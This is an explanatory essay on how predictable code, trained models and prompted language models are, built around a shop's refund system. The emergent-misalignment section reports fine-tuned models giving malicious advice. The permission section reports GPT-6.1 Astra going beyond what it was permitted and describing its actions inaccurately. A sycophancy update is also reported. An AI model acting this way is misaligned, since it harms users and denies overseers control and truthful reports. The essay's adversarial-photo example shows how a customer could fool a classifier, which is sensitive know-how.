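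In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll argues that focusing on mechanism is partly a mistake, because people can always understand a software system at a higher level, through its design and goals and through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. Focusing on the mechanism can also hide the more important question of who has power over whom. This applies to all three refund systems. The shop chose to automate its decisions and can count how many customers with a good excuse it turns away, so it can't blame a mysterious model for the result. But a customer can't learn from that count which fact about her request led to the refusal, and she may need to know that to challenge it.

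### Dennett's three ways of predicting a machine

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three *stances* that someone playing chess against a computer could take to predict its next move.

A player who takes the *physical stance* predicts the computer's moves from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do it. In practice, people use the physical stance for breakdowns. For example, they can predict that an unplugged computer won't make a move. The stance applies equally to all three refund systems, which will stop if their servers lose power.

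From the *design stance*, the player assumes that each part does its job and works out what the design will produce. This is how a programmer predicts that the refund program will refuse a request made on day 31. It also works for the three-weight model, whose formula anyone can calculate. It is much less useful for a deep network. The shop knows that training was meant to make the network agree with the staff, so it can predict that the network will decide as they would, but it will be wrong wherever the network learned something else. It can also predict that a prompted model will follow instructions, because its developer trained it to, but this is not much use when the instructions are unclear.

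A player who takes the *intentional stance* treats the computer as a rational agent. He works out what information and goals it would have, then looks for its best move. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in any other way.

The intentional stance would be a mistake with the refund program. Someone who assumed the program was trying to be fair would expect it to approve the customer who was in hospital, and would be wrong. With a deep network trained on the staff's decisions, the stance may work where the staff were reasonable, but the network can also copy their bad habits. With a prompted model, the stance is the obvious approach. The manager asks what a sensible assistant would do after reading the policy and the message, and her prediction will probably be right for most requests.

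She can't predict what the model will do in the hospital case just by assuming that it is sensible. Dennett pointed out that such predictions fail when the goals and information don't single out one best move. Chess at least has a definite way to win, but sensible people could disagree about this customer.

Dennett also insisted that the intentional stance is a practical choice. Someone can use it without believing that the machine really has beliefs, and can switch to the design stance to improve the machine. So if the manager correctly predicts a prompted model's answer by treating the model as a sensible assistant, she has learned little about how it reached that answer. Dennett also doesn't provide a way to measure how often each stance succeeds. The framework in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* is meant to supply that kind of measure.

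### The legal line in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies only to "AI systems", so it needs a definition that leaves out ordinary software. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system, designed to operate with some autonomy, that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The system may also adapt after deployment, but it doesn't have to. Recital 12, an explanatory passage in the Act, excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

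The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how to apply this definition. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Under the guidelines, the shop's two-condition program almost certainly falls outside the definition, because it only carries out fixed instructions that a person wrote. A deep network trained on past decisions and a prompted model both fall within it.

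Other cases are less clear. The guidelines include early expert systems for medical diagnosis because those systems draw conclusions from their rules, even though human experts supplied the rules. The guidelines also list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, but they exclude a chess program that searches possible moves and scores the positions with a formula. Dennett's chess computer might therefore fall outside the definition, even though he thought nobody could predict its moves from its design.

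The three-weight refund model is also hard to place. It learns from labelled examples, which the guidelines treat as a typical AI technique, and they give fraud detection trained this way as an example of an AI system. But the guidelines also exclude systems whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could achieve, and they mention logistic regression in a passage on established optimisation methods that fall outside the definition. That passage treats many years of use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. This is a strange test, since a method doesn't become more predictable or easier to explain with age.

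Lawyers had complained about this kind of inconsistency in the draft. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic behind the examples on either side of the line, and argued that the draft had magnified a contradiction in recital 12 about rules written by people. The final guidelines, published in July 2025, still contain the cases above. (The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act to simplify how its rules take effect.)

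The definition was not meant to rank systems by how predictable or explainable they are. It can cover an expert system that lists every rule it used and exclude a program so tangled that its own programmers can't understand it. Meeting the definition also brings few duties by itself, because the Act's requirements depend mainly on the risk a system poses. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements.

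The phrase "solely by natural persons" also raises a problem now that language models write code. Suppose a programmer and a language model write identical refund programs. Recital 12 clearly excludes the programmer's version. The model's version doesn't fit the wording of the exclusion, because a person didn't define all its rules. It might still fall outside the Act because it doesn't infer anything. The two programs would make the same decision about every customer and be equally easy to explain.

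## What fills the gaps that the instructions leave?

The shop's returns policy doesn't mention hospital stays, gifts, late deliveries or orders with no recorded purchase date. The manager could add a sentence about each, but customers would soon bring her new cases. Stoica and colleagues point out that most specifications other than formal ones are partly ambiguous, and that it is notoriously hard to describe every possible behaviour even of ordinary software.

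Instructions or data are *underspecified* when they fit several different behaviours equally well. The computer will still do one of them. Code, trained models and prompts differ in what determines that behaviour, and in how easily the manager can discover it before a customer does.

### Code: the gap is somewhere in the text

The refund program's `else` branch refuses every request that fails the test, including those involving circumstances the programmer never considered, such as a hospital stay. That gap is easy to find by reading the program.

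Other gaps are harder to spot. Suppose someone mistypes a purchase date as three days in the future. Then `days` is −3, which is less than 30, and the program approves a refund if the item is unopened. Or suppose the order system marks an opened item by recording "unopened" as the text "no" instead of the value false. The program is written in Python, which by default treats any text that isn't empty as true, so it would approve refunds for opened items. The programmer intended neither result, but both follow from the rules of the language.

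Some programming languages have gaps in their rules. The C standard doesn't define what happens when a program adds two signed whole numbers and the result is too big to store. This is called *undefined behaviour*, and two compilers can turn the same line into programs that act differently. A programmer can still search the code for the line that does the addition and put a check before it, though this may take a long time in a large program.

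### Training: the records may not settle the rule

Suppose the shop adds a fact to its three-weight model: whether the customer phoned. Suppose also that, in the past records, every customer who mentioned hardship phoned and nobody else did. The score now includes these two terms:

a·hardship + b·phone

In every record, *hardship* and *phone* are either both 1 or both 0, so the records can show that a + b should be 0.9, but not how to divide it between a and b. Now a customer emails about a hospital stay and wants to return a sealed item on day 40. The rest of the formula gives 1.5 − 4 + 2 = −0.5.

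| a (hardship) | b (phone) | Her score | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 | Approve |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.49 | Refuse |
| 0 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.38 | Refuse |

All three versions give identical answers on every past request, including any the shop held out for testing. The training procedure determines which version the shop gets. The columns for a and b are the same in the records, so each training step changes a and b by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. If both start at zero, they end at 0.45 each. If they start at random values, the customer's refund could depend on those values.

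*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early data determine this difference but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 (invented values) both give growth of 0.2 a day. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and less than 5% with the second.

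They then tested whether the same thing happens in deep networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On the usual held-out test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so a developer would have no reason to prefer one to another. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

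The average fell because of ordinary distribution shift, which hurt every copy. The spread widened because of underspecification. The training images didn't determine how a copy would treat pixelated ones, so that depended on the seed. Choosing the copy with the best held-out score wouldn't have helped, because that score was at most weakly related to performance on the altered images.

A larger network, pretrained on about 300 million images, did much better on pixelated images, and its results varied less. But on low-contrast images its standard deviation was still 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on the standard test. Both networks are old, but any model with more freedom than its data can constrain has the same problem.

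Sometimes the wrong rule fits the data better than the right one. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. Using the marks improved its score, and training on more photographs of the same kind would have strengthened its reliance on them. In either case, the developer needs tests aimed at a particular behaviour. The shop could change only "phoned" to "emailed" in an old request and see whether the decision changes.

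### Prompting: earlier training supplies the defaults

Stoica and colleagues imagine a user who wants to know how long it takes to drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, but leaves out the states and the means of transport. The model replies with the flight time from Venice in Italy to Paris in France. This is a sensible guess, because most text that mentions the two cities together is about Europe. The model could instead ask which Venice she means, as a person might, or at least state its assumptions so that she can correct them.

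Developers routinely rely on such guesses. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how good they are on three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each task. Each prompt stated 10 of them, and the researchers checked whether three models also met the other 10.

In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The models were best at guessing requirements about format, such as starting with a summary (70.7%), and worst at those that apply only under some condition, such as warning a traveller about bad weather (22.9%). Most of the shop's difficult cases are conditional. A prompted model will probably write a polite, well-organised reply without being told to, but the manager can't count on it to treat gifts as she would.

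The guesses were also unstable. When the researchers changed which other requirements a prompt contained, accuracy on an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much as on a stated one. When they replaced a model with a newer version, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. An update to GPT-4o between May and August 2024 made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. A shop that wanted skimmable replies but hadn't said so in its prompt could have seen its replies change although nobody had edited the prompt.

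Models miss more instructions as the list grows, so stating every requirement to fill the gaps has a drawback. Yang and colleagues got better results from one model, Llama 3.3, by searching for the requirements worth stating and leaving out those it already met or that distracted it. Accuracy rose by 3.8% on average, with prompts a little over half as long.

The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones can follow much longer lists of simple instructions, so stating every requirement is probably less of a problem now. But a manager still can't state a requirement they haven't thought of. And if a shop leaves out a requirement because its current model already meets it, the shop has to check again whenever the model changes.

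### Behaviour documents

Some AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave when no instruction covers the situation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains some fixed rules and many defaults that developers or users can override. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* sets out a "chain of command", in which OpenAI's instructions come first, then those of the developer who builds a service on the model, then those of the user. The shop counts as a developer, so if its prompt rules out all refunds after 30 days, a customer's plea shouldn't override that. If the prompt doesn't mention hardship, the model has to use its defaults.

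Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models leaves more to the model's judgement. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* compares the constitution to a letter that tries to pass on wisdom and advice, and quotes Anthropic's hope that Claude will "be a good person". According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI wants its models to follow the chain of command and not to pursue even a goal like benefiting humanity on their own initiative.

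The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticised Anthropic's approach because the model itself balances competing principles, so nobody has specified what it should do when they conflict. The criticism is fair, but it also applies in part to the Model Spec. Ranking the shop above the customer doesn't settle what a shop that wrote "approve reasonable requests" would want for someone in hospital.

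Publishing a document doesn't make a model follow it either. The company has to train the model to do so, and training can go wrong. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o more *sycophantic* (inclined to flatter and agree with users), although the Model Spec says it shouldn't be. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that companies should therefore report how closely their models follow these documents.

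OpenAI has begun to do this. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested the company's models on 596 short conversations. In one, the developer's instructions allow only a single haiku per reply, and the user asks for three. GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Older models were trained under older versions of the document, which explains some of the difference. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the conversations are simple and aren't weighted by how important or common they are.

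An outside audit found rates in a similar range for older models. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned each statement in the companies' documents into 20 test prompts and had language models judge the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's 2023 constitution in 84% of cases, and GPT-4.1 followed the Model Spec in 79%.

Some of the failures came from flaws in the Model Spec itself. One statement in it required models to help prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. The judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which someone beside a person in cardiac arrest needs to know. So the document meant to fill the gaps in prompts has gaps and mistakes of its own, and a high adherence score would be a bad sign wherever its wording is wrong.

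### Narrow training can change unrelated behaviour

A developer can also change a model's defaults by accident. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. It didn't appear in their matched controls, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it.

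Researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects also caused it (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice about the same subjects did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice, which is worrying because a developer is less likely to notice subtle errors.

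The 6,000 examples also underspecify the model's behaviour, because they fit both a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise harmless and one that is malicious in general. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for the harmless kind. They found no strong run that fitted the narrow training data as well and was better aligned elsewhere. Training seems to favour the broad change here, whereas with ResNet-50 the seed determined which of many behaviours the model learned.

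One explanation is that the model learned about villains from its pretraining text and that fine-tuning makes it act more like a villain. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four other models. Strengthening a single pattern made up to 62% of answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

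These interventions are good evidence that the patterns help cause the behaviour. It is less clear how easily the behaviour arises in practice. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on data that were half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Only one became significantly misaligned, with 18% of its answers misaligned. Wang and colleagues also found that human-written data, unlike their synthetic data, caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent.

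Claims that developers can easily reverse the effect also need care. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with 200 good examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first got an even quicker recovery in another model, which then stayed aligned when they trained it on risky financial advice a second time. But this apparent recovery depended on their safe answers being much longer than their risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

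The shop has no reason to train a model on insecure code, but it might fine-tune one on its staff's past decisions, some of which may have cheated customers. A test on held-out refund requests wouldn't show whether the model had also begun to give bad advice about other things.

### Permission in long tasks

A model that acts as an agent may take many steps to finish a task. Its instructions usually describe the result someone wants and leave out most of what the agent may do to get there. The Model Spec gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. If the shop told an agent to clear a backlog of refund requests, the agent could do so by approving every one.

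A person in that job would normally know when to stop and ask. OpenAI had trouble getting GPT-6.1 Astra to do the same, and in September 2026 it shelved the model's planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond what it was permitted to do without asking. In some tests it also described its actions inaccurately, so a user might not have learned that it had overstepped.

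According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the same model was less likely than before to stop partway through a task, but it sometimes turned to outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles. An instruction to finish the job doesn't specify which obstacles are limits the agent should respect.

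Neither report shows how often the model overstepped. Guo and Wolfe's compliance scores don't help, because their test conversations don't include agents.

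## Does the same request get the same answer?

Suppose the manager tries a prompted model on the request from the customer who was in hospital, and the model refuses it. She can rely on that result only if the model would also refuse when the same request arrives again, when another customer describes the same situation in different words, and after the company that runs the model updates it.

Chen and colleagues write that a prompt can give different outputs for the same input, while code usually gives the same output. Code's output can also vary, and the reasons help explain why a prompted model's output does.

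### Repeating a request to code or a trained model

The refund program counts the days since purchase, so its answer depends on when it receives the request. A customer who applies just before midnight on day 30 gets a refund, but one who sends an identical request two minutes later doesn't.

Timing also matters if a shop runs several copies of the program at once. Suppose a customer clicks twice and two copies receive the same request at the same moment. Each looks for an earlier refund, finds none and pays out. If one copy had run slightly sooner, the other would have found that refund and refused to pay again.

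A third cause is rounding. Computers usually store fractions as *floating-point* numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. Every addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the correct answer, zero. If a program adds numbers in whatever order its parallel parts finish, its total may differ slightly from one run to the next.

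A programmer can deal with all of these. She can record the time of the request and use that instead of the current time, lock an order while one copy of the program is working on it, and always add the numbers in the same sequence.

Training a task-specific model twice with different random seeds can produce two different models, because the seed usually sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. This happened with D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers. Even the same seed may not reproduce a network exactly. Thinking Machines Lab points out that one operation in training language models often adds numbers in whatever order the processor's cores finish.

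The weights stay fixed once training ends, so the model gives the same request the same probability each time, except perhaps for differences in the last few digits. Those differences could change the decision only if the probability was almost exactly at the cut-off. The shop can therefore expect steady answers until it retrains, when it may get a different model.

### Temperature

A prompted model also has fixed weights, but most services add randomness on purpose. At each step, the model computes a score z for every token it could produce next. A formula called the *softmax* turns these scores into probabilities:

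pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the *temperature*, which the shop can often set. Dividing by a small T widens the differences between the scores, so the highest-scoring token becomes more likely. A large T has the opposite effect.

Suppose, to keep things simple, that the model states its decision in a single token and that only three tokens are possible. With these invented scores, the hospital request would come out as follows:

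| Decision | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Approve | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Escalate | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

If the customer sent the same request twice, the chance of getting the same decision both times would be 0.70² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.54 at a temperature of 1 and about 0.83 at 0.5. But lowering the temperature makes the most likely decision more common whether or not it is right. If the shop should approve this request, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of a correct decision from 20% to 7%.

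Real models can give different answers to the same request. Mehta (2026) put questions from seven standard tests to four open models in *Format Sensitivity Index*, running each question in each prompt format with five random seeds. In 42.3% of cases, the five runs didn't all give the same answer. These were fairly small models from 2024, so current ones may be steadier.

Fixing the seed makes the software repeat its random choices, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed controls only the random draw. The scores can still change.

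### Why temperature 0 can still vary

At a temperature of exactly 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the token with the highest score. With no random draw, the same request should produce the same reply every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. Its researchers also found that when a language model produces a reply, the order of the additions normally doesn't depend on which of the processor's cores finishes first. This showed that a common explanation for varying answers, that the cores finish in a different order on each run and so add numbers in a different order, is mostly wrong for language models.

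The main cause they identified is that a server processes requests from many users together, in a *batch*, because this is faster. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum by itself. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one long sum between several cores and add up their partial totals. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding, which slightly changes the scores. If two tokens have almost the same score, a different one may now come first. The rest of the reply can then change too, because every later token depends on the text so far.

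The reply to the shop's customer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, because the number of requests affects the arithmetic. The content of those other requests doesn't affect the reply. The server is deterministic in the sense that an identical set of requests would produce identical replies, but the shop sees and controls only its own request.

The researchers measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

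Both answers are true, and a change of wording matters much less to the shop than a change of decision. In the table above, refusal leads approval by 1.25, and a rounding difference would rarely close a gap that large. If the two were almost level, the same request could be approved one time and refused the next. The risk is probably greater for a model that reasons at length before it decides, because a small early difference can lead to larger ones as the text continues. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in such models. It also found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors could change the replies.

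#### What repeatable replies cost

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 replies about Feynman were then identical, but the new calculations made the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

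The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, have since brought the average overhead down to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). But a request that needs a repeatable reply can also slow down requests that don't. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single such request forced its whole batch through the slower calculations, and the server's output fell by 56%. *LLM-42* therefore proposes generating text at full speed, then checking it with a repeatable calculation and redoing any part that differs. Only the requests that need repeatability need the check. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the batches so that their size stays the same, which lets the server keep most of its fast calculations.

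Answers can also vary because servers reuse earlier calculations. Many of the shop's requests start with the same system prompt and returns policy, so a server can save time by storing its calculations for that part and reusing them. Reuse changes how many tokens the server processes together, which changes the rounding. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied this effect by sending every request alone, so that no other user's request could interfere. It also points out that SGLang's developers measured the speed of their repeatable mode with reuse switched off, so the 34% figure doesn't show how much slower that mode would be for a shop with a long system prompt.

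### Small changes to the request

Two customers in the same position hardly ever send identical messages, so in practice the shop should worry more about rewording than about repetition.

The refund program ignores the message, so rewording it can't affect the decision. One extra day can turn an approval into a refusal, but anyone can see in the code where that happens. It is almost as easy to find where the three-weight model's decision changes, because its formula shows where the probability crosses 0.5.

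A deep network also has jumps, but nobody can find them by reading its weights. People can exploit them with an *adversarial example*, an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets it wrong.

Suppose the shop asks customers for a photo and uses a classifier to judge whether the item is unopened. In this simplified example with invented numbers, the classifier's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one brightness value by 0.01 moves the score by only 0.0001. But a dishonest customer who knows the weights can brighten every point with a positive weight by 0.01 and darken every point with a negative weight by the same amount. Together, these changes raise the score by 1. If the photo originally scored −0.4, it now scores 0.6, and the classifier's probability that the item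 is unopened rises from 0.40 to 0.65.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.01. This is why a classifier can handle ordinary blur and noise well but fail on a photo that someone has altered deliberately. A deep network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but tiny changes can add up in much the same way. Because a fixed network is deterministic, if it misclassifies an altered photo once, it will misclassify that photo every time.

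#### Does the format of a prompt matter?

Prompted models can react strongly to changes that nobody intended as an attack. The best-known early evidence comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. On 53 classification tasks, they changed only the layout of the prompts: capital letters, spaces, punctuation between a label and its text, and the numbering of options. They tried ten plausible layouts for each task. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy. The largest gap, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points.

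Larger models, extra solved examples and training on instructions didn't remove the effect. The researchers also couldn't recommend a single layout, because a layout that suited one model often didn't suit another.

Some of this sensitivity may have come from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right option a higher probability than the other valid options. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that such scoring can penalise a model that would have written the right answer in a different form. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 differently worded templates. When they scored a small open model, Gemma 2, by the probability of each option, its measured accuracy on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged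 the written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point.

That is strong evidence about average scores, but individual answers were less stable. People checked a sample of 50 questions from each of six tests, and for 73% of these questions the answer was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. Hua and colleagues treat this as further support for their view, but for more than a quarter of the questions, rewording changed whether the model got the answer right. Averages can stay steady because gains on some questions cancel out losses on others. A steady average wouldn't help a customer whose wording happened to lead to a refusal, because each customer gets only one decision.

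A scoring artefact can also be a real fault in a working system. Mehta told Phi-4, one of the four models in the seed experiment, to reply in JSON, a standard data format, with no other formatting, but 85.3% of its replies began with a formatting mark. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of the replies, and the model's measured accuracy was 0.7%. A researcher could fix that score by using a more lenient program, but if the shop's payment code expected plain JSON, it would fail on nearly every request.

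Mehta also found that changing the format moved Phi-4's accuracy by 76 points on average, but Qwen-2.5-72B's by only 2. Mehta cut off every reply after 24 tokens, which probably made formats with longer replies look worse than they are. Many services can now force replies into a required format. This would help the payment code, but the decision inside a valid reply could still be wrong.

#### Newer models and typing mistakes

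Tests of more recent models suggest that the problem is smaller but still exists. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models on multiple-choice questions. They altered the questions in ways that shouldn't affect the right answer, such as adding typos, splitting words, putting quotation marks around the prompt or paraphrasing it. Of the altered questions that people and a language model checked, 99.8% still contained all the crucial information.

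This table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the two commercial models lost, on average over six tests, from the most harmful change of each kind:

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered words, such as typos | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Added characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

These figures show the worst change in each group, so a typical change did less damage. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more. But when Claude wrote out its reasoning, its average loss from three of the most harmful word changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The first row matters most to the shop because customers often make typing mistakes.

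Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Each answer counts as Y = 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The total variance then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The first part is large when some questions are consistently harder than others. The second part comes from questions that the model answers correctly under some wordings but not others. This second part made up more than a quarter of the total for the commercial models and roughly half for most of the open models.

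Wording can explain a large percentage of the variance even when it affects few questions. Suppose a model answers 98 questions out of 100 correctly in every wording, and the other two correctly in half the wordings. Its accuracy is 99%, so the total variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The two unstable questions contribute 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, which is about half. The researchers also ran each version of a question only once, so some of the variation they attribute to wording may have been chance.

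For the manager, a more useful measure is how often the decision itself changes. She could take some difficult past requests, write each one in several ways, with and without typing mistakes, and compare the decisions. She should also send each version more than once so that she can tell the effect of the wording from the effect of temperature.

### When the model changes and the prompt doesn't

When a programmer updates the refund program, other people can read exactly what she changed. If she shortens the return period from 30 days to 14, they can see that this affects only customers who return unopened items between day 15 and day 30. A new version of the programming language or a software library can also change what the program does, but the shop can usually keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

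A task-specific model that the shop runs itself changes only when the shop retrains it. A prompted model usually runs on another company's servers, and that company may replace the model while the shop's prompt stays the same. The shop can compare two versions of its own prompt line by line, but it can't compare the model's weights that way.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew attention to this problem by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task was to say whether a number was prime. The first tests used only prime numbers, and GPT-4 seemed to have become drastically worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". When Narayanan and Kapoor tested composite numbers, the decline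 vanished, as TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) reported.

The revised study used equal numbers of primes and composites, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's March score is too high for a model that nearly always guessed "prime", so the critics weren't entirely right about that version. The June version of GPT-4 had stopped writing out its working, even though the prompt asked for it, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4.

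AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* makes the critics' more important point, that a model can have a capability that a particular prompt doesn't elicit. In a later talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they had found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capabilities, but that people now needed slightly different prompts to elicit them.

In the study, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed. The model had become better at programming but less useful to anyone whose software ran its replies directly. A change in behaviour causes trouble for a business that hasn't edited its prompt, even if the model's capabilities are intact.

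#### Measuring the effect of an update

An average score can hide most of the changes an update makes. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical exam fell by about 4 percentage points between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, gives a simple measure of this kind of change. If g(x) is the outcome that the system chooses for request x, the drift between two versions is the probability that they choose different outcomes:

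D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Suppose the shop runs both versions on 1,000 past requests, and each version approves 600. The new version refuses 50 that the old one approved and approves 50 that the old one refused. The approval rate is the same, but 100 of the 1,000 decisions changed, so D is 10%. Some of those changes may be improvements, and the manager has to read the 100 requests to find out. D also wouldn't increase if a reply kept the same decision but gave the customer a wrong reason for it.

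Some of the drift may be due to chance, so the shop should also run the old version twice and count how often the answers differ. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this with GPT-3.5 on opinion-survey questions. Two runs of the March version gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version gave different answers to 7.0%. The March and June versions gave different answers to 27%, so most of that difference must have come from the update.

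More recent tests suggest updates still change behaviour in ways an average score would miss. *ReCatcher* (2025) found that GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at handling missing declarations and imports in code. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared several versions of Claude on programming tasks. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable, but tasks involving JSON changed more. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped with errors too early on some of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 changed the type of error their code reported.

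In one case, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. *Test Before You Deploy* suggests that the company had changed something without announcing it. That is possible, but a single failure could also come from random sampling. The study was small and done by hand, so it is better evidence that results can change this way than of how often they do.

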